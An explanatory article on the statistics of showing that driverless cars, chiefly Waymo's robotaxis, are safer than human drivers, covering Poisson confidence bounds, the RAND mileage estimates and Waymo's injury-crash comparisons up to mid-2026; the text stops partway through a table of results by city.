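# Proving that driverless cars are safe when serious crashes are rare

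## What a claim that a driverless car is safe has to show

A driverless car uses sensors and software to do all the driving, with nobody at the wheel ready to take over. Such cars have carried the public in American cities since 2020, when Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Whether these cars are safe is partly an engineering question and partly a statistical one. The statistical question is hard because the crashes people most want to prevent are very rare per mile driven.

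### What the system does, and where

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. The standard defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5.

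Below Level 3 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, a person is driving and must supervise constantly, steering, braking or accelerating as needed for safety. The scale's summary chart (SAE International, 2021) puts warnings and momentary assistance at Level 0, help with either steering or speed at Level 1, and help with both at once at Level 2. A Level 3 feature drives under limited conditions, but the person has to take over on request. A Level 4 feature also drives only under limited conditions, but within them nobody has to take over. A Level 5 feature would drive under all conditions. Level 4 is the highest level on the road today, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

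For safety evidence, the important difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is who catches the software's mistakes. A Level 2 car's crash rate reflects both the software and the person supervising it, so a good record may mean only that the drivers paid attention. The same is true of a Level 4 car tested with a safety driver aboard. Only driverless miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle, show how the system performs alone. Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", though Teoh and colleagues point out that many of them had no rider either. Even a car with no driver aboard may get help from a remote operator, and federal crash reports use the same category whether that operator steers the car or only advises it.

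A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for traffic jams on freeways and a feature for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. The crash record of one would probably reveal little about the safety of the other. So the claim that "this car is safer than a human driver" is incomplete until it names the domain. When a company adds freeways or a snowy city, its old record covers only part of the new claim.

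### Counting miles and grading crashes

A count of crashes means little until it is divided by the amount of driving, which is usually measured in vehicle miles travelled. One vehicle moving one mile counts as one vehicle mile, however many people are in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, explains in the glossary of *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* that officials calculate the national total by estimating the average daily traffic on each stretch of road, then multiplying by its length and the number of days in the year. For driverless cars, the mileage comes from the companies, and no national rule requires them to publish it. Waymo publishes its mileage, but Teoh and colleagues found that other operators release no figures or very limited ones, so outsiders cannot work out a proper crash rate for those companies, even if their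 crash reports are complete.

A mile is also a crude unit, because it counts the same on an empty freeway as on a street full of schoolchildren, and the same for very different vehicles. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* reports 0.63 occupant deaths per 100 million miles for light trucks, which include SUVs and pickups, and 28 for motorcycles.

American police record how badly each person in a crash was hurt on the KABCO scale, which is named for its five grades. The definitions below follow the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event*, which reproduces the national guideline. The counts are NHTSA's for 2023, and the rates are those counts divided by the 3.25 trillion miles driven that year.

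| Grade | Meaning | People, US, 2023 | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Death within 30 days of the crash | 40,901 | 1.26 |
| A | Suspected serious injury, such as a broken limb, heavy bleeding or paralysis | 185,067 | 5.7 |
| B | Suspected minor injury, visible at the scene, such as a bruise or small cut | 861,937 | 27 |
| C | Possible injury: pain, limping or nausea with no visible wound (the count includes injuries of unknown severity) | 1,395,577 | 43 |
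| O | No apparent injury | – | – |

Analysts usually grade a crash by its most severe injury. A crash in which everyone is graded O (no apparent injury) counts as property damage only.

The grades are coarse, so a broken arm and a broken spine can both be an A. The word "suspected" is there because a police officer, not a doctor, usually fills in the form. States long used different definitions of a serious injury, so older figures for serious injuries are not always comparable between states. *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*, from the Federal Highway Administration, gave states until April 2019 to adopt a single definition.

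The newest official death rate, an early estimate, is 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 (NHTSA press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*, November 10, 2026). The rate for a full year can be higher than the rate for its first half. In 2025 the first-half rate was 1.05, while NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the full year at 1.10.

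NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) covers the best recent year for a breakdown of crashes by severity. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles that year, and 39,254 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 84 million miles. Dividing the report's crash counts by the same mileage gives about 51 injury crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 2 million miles, and about 188 police-reported crashes of every kind, or one roughly every 530,000 miles.

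A robotaxi company counts each crash that involves one of its vehicles, so its record should be compared with the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. In 2023 that rate was 1.80 vehicles per 100 million miles. The rate of fatal crashes was lower, at 1.16, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. The death rate was 1.26, because some crashes kill several people. This is about 30% lower than the vehicle rate, so using it would hold the company to too strict a standard.

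Official crash data is most reliable for deaths and least reliable for minor collisions, which are far more common. NHTSA counts every fatal crash on public roads but estimates the rest from a sample of police reports, and many crashes are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates that 13.1 million crashes took place in 2024, including unreported ones, compared with NHTSA's estimate of 6.18 million.

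### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a driverless car safe may mean that it crashes less than the average human driver, that it crashes less than a sober and attentive one, or that it poses no unreasonable risk. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others.

The most common comparison is with the average human driver, and Waymo makes it on its public safety page. It needs a human baseline, which is the crash rate of human drivers over comparable driving. That average includes a lot of very bad driving. NHTSA attributes 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 to crashes in which at least one driver was over the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, and 29% to crashes that involved speeding (the two groups overlap). Beating the average is still worth showing, because we would need that comparison to know whether fewer people would die if driverless cars replaced a representative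 share of today's driving, including drunk driving.

A claim that a driverless car is safer than the average driver is less helpful to a passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober. In 2024, the national death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles, including 0.36 from alcohol-impaired crashes. Subtracting those deaths leaves 0.83 as a rough estimate for sober drivers. A system with a death rate of 1.0 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than that estimate. The estimate is too low, though, because it still counts the miles that drunk people drove and excludes every crash in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, a risk that driverless cars also face.

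Driver attention is even harder to account for. NHTSA's records for 2023 listed distraction for 5.4% of drivers in fatal crashes, but listed the contributing factors as unknown for 34.8%. These records can't establish the death rate for attentive drivers, so that baseline has to come from other data or from a model of how a careful driver would react.

"Unreasonable risk" is a different standard, taken from American vehicle-safety law, which defines safety as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury. A low crash rate helps to show that a car meets this standard but is not enough, because the standard also covers particular hazards that the maker could reasonably have found and removed. Teoh and colleagues recall a crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of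 a Cruise car, which dragged them along the road and probably made their injuries worse. A good average across the fleet would not excuse the dragging. Averages can also hide who bears the risk, since a fleet could cut deaths among its passengers and still be worse than human drivers at noticing cyclists.

A system might also have no single fault that an investigator could identify and still crash more often than human drivers, because it is slightly worse at everything. To show that its cars are safe, a company therefore has to gather evidence about hazards and evidence about crash rates separately.

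### Evidence from before release and after it

Before a system carries the public without a driver, its safety can only be forecast from simulation, closed-track trials, engineering analysis and road tests with a safety driver. The simulated traffic may differ from real traffic, and the safety driver may have prevented the crash that would have been most informative.

After a driverless car is released, crash reports, mileage and insurance claims provide more direct evidence of its safety than was available before release. But this evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and by then the company may have changed the software. Waymo likewise describes its road statistics as retrospective and uses a safety case to judge whether the system is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

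Someone has to judge whether the risk is unreasonable before the first driverless trip, when there is no driverless record. A comparison with human drivers can be tested directly only after driverless trips have begun.

### Who has to decide

The reviewers of these claims make different decisions. A company's own safety board first decides whether a given version of the software may drive without a human driver in a given domain. The board has the most data and the strongest commercial reason to approve it. If the company brings in an independent assessor, the assessor checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument.

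Public authorities get involved at different stages. State regulators can decide whether a company may test driverless cars or carry passengers on their roads. California has required companies testing these vehicles to report crashes since 2014. NHTSA does not approve new cars before they go on sale. It mainly decides whether a vehicle already on the road has a defect serious enough for a recall, and since 2021 it has required operators to report crashes, mostly to help it make that decision. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates individual crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. It recently began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

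Frequent, cheap crashes are useful in themselves to insurers, who have to set a price. A journal referee has the narrower job of deciding whether a study compared like with like. Researchers have listed the common pitfalls in such comparisons in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist.

Nearly all of these people would like to know how often the car kills or badly injures someone, but they are least likely to have that figure because deaths and serious injuries are the rarest outcomes in the data. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by mid-2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 510 police-reported crashes, about 140 injury crashes and about three deaths at the national rates for 2024. National rates are a poor match for the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, but they show how much rarer deaths are than crashes. Five hundred crashes are enough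 to estimate a rate with some confidence, but three deaths are too few, because one more or one fewer could easily be luck and would change the rate by a third.

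## How many miles it takes to prove a low death rate

Statisticians describe the luck in a small count of deaths with the Poisson distribution, which applies to counts of rare events that happen independently of one another. If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile and drives n miles, the expected number of deaths is λn, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). Most of the argument over how many miles are enough comes out of this one formula.

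### What a record without deaths can rule out

When k is zero, the formula reduces to e^(−λn), the chance that a fleet with death rate λ drives n miles without killing anyone. A high λ makes such a run unlikely, so when a fleet completes one, the usual convention is to reject any rate that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the record, is about 3/n.

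*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. The study used a slightly different model, which treats each mile as a pass or a fail, but the two models give the same answer when probabilities are this small. The confidence level matters more. The fleet would need 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes accept for components, and 422 million at 99%.

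The 95% means that a fleet with a rate of exactly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would drive 275 million miles without a death only one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that a particular fleet's rate is below 1.09. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption about how safe the fleet was likely to be before it drove those miles.

Deaths raise the requirement quickly. The table below gives exact Poisson values, calculated for the same rate of 1.09.

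| Deaths seen | Highest expected number still compatible (95%) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the version of the test that allows no deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate 80% lower than the human rate has a 55% chance. A reviewer who required a death-free record would reject many systems that save lives.

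### The RAND study's billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two harder questions about fleets that do sometimes kill people. One was how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate with reasonable precision. The random error in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√x. For a 95% confidence interval to extend 20% either side of the estimate, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, so x is about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing 96 deaths.

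Their other question was how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is better than human drivers. Here the answer depends on how much better it really is. If A is the true reduction as a fraction and λ₀ is the human rate, their formula can be rearranged as

n = (1 − A)/A² × (z₁ + z₂)² / λ₀

The number z₁ is 1.645 if the test allows a 5% risk of declaring a fleet safer when it is not. The number z₂ depends on the statistical power, which is the test's chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

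For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate, the formula gives about 5 billion miles if z₂ is zero, but the power is then only 50%. At that distance, the upper bound on the fleet's rate on average equals the human rate, so in half of all trials the bound would exceed the human rate by chance and a safer fleet would fail. Raising the power to 80% requires a z₂ of 0.842, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles. At the same power, proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

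Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. The 275 million death-free miles would take 12.5 years, the 8.8 billion miles about 400 years, and the 11.3 billion miles 518 years. The assumed fleet was larger than Google's at the time, which had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

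Several assumptions in "Driving to Safety" make the task look easier than it is. The report treats the human death rate as constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and might keep falling while a fleet drives its test miles. The report also uses the rate for all vehicles, including motorcycles. The human rate is lower without motorcycles, so driverless cars would have to drive further to prove they beat it.

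### An older result about critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft software had faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier. Their target for the worst failures was often one per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could confirm a rate that low just by running the software and waiting for failures. By the rule of 3/n, the test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

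Butler and Finelli also showed that combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the need for so much testing. A designer might have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that a disaster requires most of them to fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is very low. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

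Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, should give it about even odds of running for another t hours. By this reasoning, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death, and has no other evidence in its favour, has about a 50% chance of driving the next 275 million without one. To be nearly sure from testing alone that the fleet will drive a given distance without a death, we would need to have tested it over a far longer distance.

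A low death rate is easier to prove for cars than for airliners. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, some 270 times the aviation target. Thousands of cars can also gather hours at once. A robotaxi fleet can therefore do enough testing, though slowly and at high cost, whereas this is infeasible for an airliner's control software.

### Why a large improvement is easier to prove

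Figures like the 11 billion miles became the best known from this work, but that one applies to a fleet only 20% better than human drivers. The factor (1 − A)/A² in the formula falls from 20 for a 20% reduction to 2 for a 50% reduction and about 0.3 for an 80% reduction.

The RAND formula becomes unreliable at that end. It uses the normal distribution (the bell curve), which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of events is above 30. For an 80% reduction, the formula gives 177 million miles, over which the fleet's expected number of deaths is less than half of one. The next table gives new calculations, not RAND's, based on the exact Poisson distribution, with a one-sided 5% test and at least 80% power. The last column uses a human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which better reflects the kind of driving that robotaxis do.

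| True reduction in the fatal rate | Miles needed, human rate of 1.09 | Miles needed, human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 880 million |
| 80% | 580 million | 290 million |
| 90% | 435 million | 215 million |
| 95% | 275 million | 136 million |

However safe the cars are, the distance required is never less than 3/n, because a record without fatal crashes means little unless human drivers would be expected to have at least three over the same distance.

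Fleets have also grown. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170 million driverless miles as of December 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, an increase of about 17 million a month. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 16 months instead of RAND's 12.5 years, but 11.3 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. An NHTSA recall notice (2026) that June covered up to 3,871 of the company's driving systems. Kalra and Paddock wrote that with 100 cars, it would not be practical to prove any improvement in deaths between 5% and 90%. A fleet of thousands has made it practical to prove an improvement of 80% or more, though only after the cars are released.

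Another objection is that RAND set the wrong test. A regulator might be content to know that driverless cars are not much worse than people. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and Kalra and Paddock mention it as an option. Suppose the regulator would tolerate a death rate up to 20% above the human one, and the fleet's rate is actually 20% below it. RAND's formula then gives 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the original figure. However, a fleet somewhat more deadly than human drivers could legitimately pass this test.

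Waymo points to the harm of waiting, citing another RAND study. In that study's model, releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a fair argument against demanding near-perfection. It helps less with proving safety, because the model assumes the cars are already slightly safer, and it takes billions of miles to confirm a small reduction in the death rate.

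### What Waymo's miles can show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues' data allow a test on the largest driverless fleet in the United States. The calculation below is new and uses published figures; neither the researchers nor Waymo made it.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, in the places and years in which Waymo operated through the end of 2024. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal involvements in 271.3 million miles. With 6 expected, the Poisson formula gives a 1.8% chance of 0 or 1 and a 6.3% chance of 2 or fewer. Waymo would therefore need to have had no more than 1 over that distance for its rate to be significantly lower at the usual 5% level.

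If Waymo had really cut the rate by 80%, it would expect 1.2 fatal involvements and have a 66% chance of ending up with 0 or 1. The test would therefore miss a reduction that large about a third of the time. The chance of detecting the reduction rises to 88% if it is 90%, and falls to 20% if it is 50%.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human death rate. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report to police happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Deaths are rarer at low speeds, so 6 may be too many to expect of human drivers on the streets where Waymo drives. If the right number is 4, a single fatal crash is enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Random error in the human figure is negligible, because a count of 4,895 is precise to within about 3%. Waymo likewise says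 of its own comparisons that once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly reduces the uncertainty in the result.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had been in no fatal crashes through the end of 2024, in about 50 million miles. That was not yet informative, since human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

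Two fatal crashes have been documented since then within the period of the 271.3 million miles. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo or the line of vehicles it was in. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit them and drove away.

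Waymo's published results suggest few, if any, fatal crashes beyond the two already known. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies that it counted three. If both known fatal crashes are among those three, at most one other could have been fatal, unless Waymo left a fatal crash out of the comparison or is still waiting for the police report on one.

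With two fatal involvements, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate of 2.2. The 95% upper bound is 2.3, so the record is some evidence of fewer deaths but narrowly falls short of proof at that confidence level. A third fatal crash would put the upper bound clearly above the human rate.

Crashes in which somebody else drove into a Waymo belong in the count because the human figure of 4,895 also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Removing blameless crashes from only one side would bias the comparison, and removing them from both would shrink the numbers further. If half of the human involvements were blameless, the expected number would fall to 3, and even zero crashes would be right at the 5% threshold.

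Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths in the areas where it drives, so it does not publish a separate result for them. It has published the human fatal-crash rates it plans to use, and says it will make the comparison once a power analysis shows that significance may be detectable. With two involvements in fatal crashes, the result would become significant at about 286 million miles, which Waymo would have reached within a month or so of June at its recent pace. A third would raise the threshold to about 352 million. Committing to a baseline and a trigger in advance is good practice, because a company that recalculated every month and announced the first favourable result would run a risk of false success well above 5%.

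A third death has followed, though outside both the period and the five areas that the 271.3 million miles cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported it from Dallas in August. Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) says that an SUV threw the man about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5, and that he struck its left rear side. Police said that nobody was at fault. Any later count that includes Dallas will have to include this crash, the city's miles and its human death rate.

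### What a single death can show

A small fleet can instead have a death so early that its death rate looks terrible. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The crash damaged public confidence and, according to Teoh and colleagues, helped end Uber's programme.

Suppose Uber's cars had driven 3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. One death in 3 million miles is 33 per 100 million, about thirty times the national rate. But when one death is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could therefore lie between 0.8 and 186 deaths per 100 million miles, and the RAND study's human rate of 1.09 falls just inside that range. If the cars had driven only 2 million miles, the range would start at 1.3 and the human rate would fall outside it. Any conclusion that the cars were deadlier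 than human drivers is therefore weak, because it depends on an uncertain mileage figure.

The timing also biases the estimate upward, because people calculate the rate in response to a death, when it is at its highest. An average human driver would have had about a 3% chance of a death within 3 million miles, but several companies were testing cars at the time, so the chance that at least one would have an early death was higher. These miles also weren't driverless, since a safety driver was aboard.

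### When the risk changes along the way

The textbook model assumes that every mile carries the same risk. If the risk instead varies between streets or software versions, the number of deaths still follows a Poisson distribution as long as the deaths are independent. The bound of 3/n then applies to the average risk over the miles already driven, which may differ from the risk of the car on the road today.

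Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles in its results, across many versions of software and hardware. The company argues that splitting them by version would reduce statistical power too much, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely pool data, as in studies that combine automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles do come from the first half of 2026. If each version is safer than the last, pooling makes Waymo's current version look less safe than it is, because the older miles raise the average crash rate.

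Pooling is riskier when an update makes the cars less safe. NHTSA's recall notice from June 2026 concerned software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. If the fleet's fatal rate were 80% below the human rate, at 0.44 per 100 million miles, and a new release doubled it, the release would cause one extra fatal involvement per 227 million miles. That is more than a year of driving at Waymo's recent pace, so nobody would notice the change from the count of deaths.

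Restarting the count with each release is no better. A version that drove 51 million miles in three months without a death would have an upper bound of 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Splitting the count by city has the same effect. In its June 2026 update, Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the company's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Cars just as safe as that driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

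### When crashes are not independent

The assumption of independence is less likely to hold, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all at once in Wuhan, stopping across the city and on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

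Two cars from the same fleet can also be involved in the same crash. Teoh and colleagues found two minor collisions between Cruise cars in the spring of 2023, and *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported a November crash that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries. A fatal crash of that kind would add two to a count of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, even though it is one event.

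Occasional crashes that kill two people barely change the totals, but a fault shared across a fleet could change them a lot. Suppose every death came from a failure that killed ten people. After n miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the bound on the death rate is 30/n. Driving 275 million miles without a death would then rule out only death rates above 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

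The example is extreme, but a faulty update or a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock list among the new risks, could reach thousands of cars within hours. When a fleet drives 17 million miles in a month on one release, those miles test the release many times against ordinary traffic but test the process for approving releases only once.

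## Comparing driverless cars' crash rates with human drivers'

Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes for a firm comparison with human drivers, but they have been in plenty of lesser ones. By the end of June 2026 they had been in 183 crashes that injured somebody. If a fleet has x crashes in m miles, and human drivers have y crashes in n miles, the rate ratio is

(x/m) / (y/n)

A ratio of 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes per mile. All four numbers depend on choices about what to include, and some of those choices change the ratio more than chance does.

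The RAVE checklist sets out recommended practice for comparing driverless cars' crash rates with human drivers'. Its 15 authors include Teoh and Kidd, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and several Waymo researchers. Under the checklist, researchers should match the fleet's driving to the human driving as closely as the records allow, deal openly with differences in how crashes are reported, and state results as crashes per mile. Waymo says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard. The checklist still leaves a lot to researchers' judgement. Teams from Waymo and IIHS both drew on it, but their injury rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

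### Which crashes count

Operators report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers any crash in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Until June 2025, they had to report any contact that caused damage, however minor. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

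Human drivers seldom report minor scrapes to the police, so the choice of which driverless crashes to count can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 83% higher. If we count only the 64 Waymo crashes that the researchers thought a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. If we count only the 25 they were sure a reasonable person would have reported, it was 88% lower.

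NHTSA raised its crash-reporting threshold on June 16, 2025. Operators must now report crashes without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000. They must also report crashes with less damage if no other vehicle was involved or if their own car did the striking. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) objected that the new rule is lopsided because it counts a light bump between vehicles only when the robotaxi hits the other one. No human crash data follow that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its crash total with human drivers'. Operators must still report crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo's main results now rely on those.

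The definition of an injury crash has also changed. Waymo at first left out crashes with reported injuries of "unknown" severity. It began counting them in October 2024, after Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, two outsiders who had analyzed the data, contacted the company. It also added a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless bike hit a Waymo, because police records would have included a human driver in the same crash.

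Waymo counts a crash in the most severe category, "serious injury or worse", if police graded it A or K on the KABCO scale. But it requests police reports only for crashes that its own federal filing labelled serious or fatal. If Waymo labelled an injury "moderate" and a police officer graded it A, the crash would not be counted. The category contains only three crashes, so missing even one or two would considerably understate the rate.

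### Counting vehicles and miles

The human crash rate must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for lesser crashes as well as fatal ones. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the crash rate is one per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Nationally, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so using the rate of crashes would overstate a robotaxi's crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.8.

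Police records leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash and vehicles that were properly parked. Waymo excludes the same cases from its count, which makes the two more comparable but can omit crashes that its cars helped cause. If a robotaxi braked so strangely that two cars behind it collided without hitting it, neither of Waymo's main counts, of injuries and of airbag deployments, would include the crash.

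Waymo's mileage comes from its own logs, and IIHS relied on those figures too. Waymo would have to have reported about three times its true mileage for the 68% reduction to disappear. Official estimates of human mileage can be unreliable for a single city. In the federal figures for the San Francisco area, driving on ordinary streets rose 28% between 2023 and 2024, while injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in the state's reporting.

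### Building the human baseline

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Some correction is fair, because Waymo's own count includes injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. However, 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo's confidence intervals also do not account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Without the correction, the estimated number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

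Location matters nearly as much. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which tends to be the dense parts of a city, where everybody crashes more. Waymo divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

baseline = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is the cell's share of Waymo's miles and r is its human crash rate. When Waymo introduced this method in 2024, it raised the human baseline by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. Critics might suspect an adjustment that makes the company look better, but the unweighted figure would compare downtown robotaxis with suburban commuters. If we removed both corrections, and the 29% still applied, the injury reduction would be about 66%. That is too harsh on Waymo, but it is a useful indication of how much of the 82% depends on modelling.

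The weighting cannot adjust for time of day because human mileage for each cell is available only as an annual average. Crash rates are higher late at night. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than humans do, the human baseline is too low and the true reduction is larger than the published one.

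Both teams also exclude freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened. Waymo has begun driving on freeways but says it has too few miles there for a comparison, so the results below apply only to ordinary streets.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo publishes rates and percentages, from which we can recover the counts. The intervals below are new calculations from those counts.

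| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

Waymo computes its intervals with a method that the statistician Wayne Nelson described in 1970. Suppose the fleet drives m miles, human drivers drive n miles, and the true ratio of the fleet's crash rate to theirs is r. Each crash in the combined total then has a probability of rm/(rm + n) of being the fleet's, so a binomial interval for the fleet's share of crashes can be converted into an interval for r. Human drivers cover so many more miles that treating their crash rate as exactly known gives almost the same interval. The fleet's count of 183 crashes is compatible with a true expected number between 157 and 212. Dividing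 those by 1,024, the number expected at the human rate over the same miles, gives ratios of 0.15 and 0.21.

Waymo's results to December 2025 showed a 92% reduction in serious crashes, which also implies three crashes, against an expected 38. So in the next six months, human drivers would have had about 20 more, and Waymo recorded none. That could easily be luck, since at their earlier rate Waymo's cars would have had about a one-in-five chance of recording none. It could also be partly due to delay, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the police report.

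Injury crashes are numerous enough to split by city.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% (62% to 78%) |
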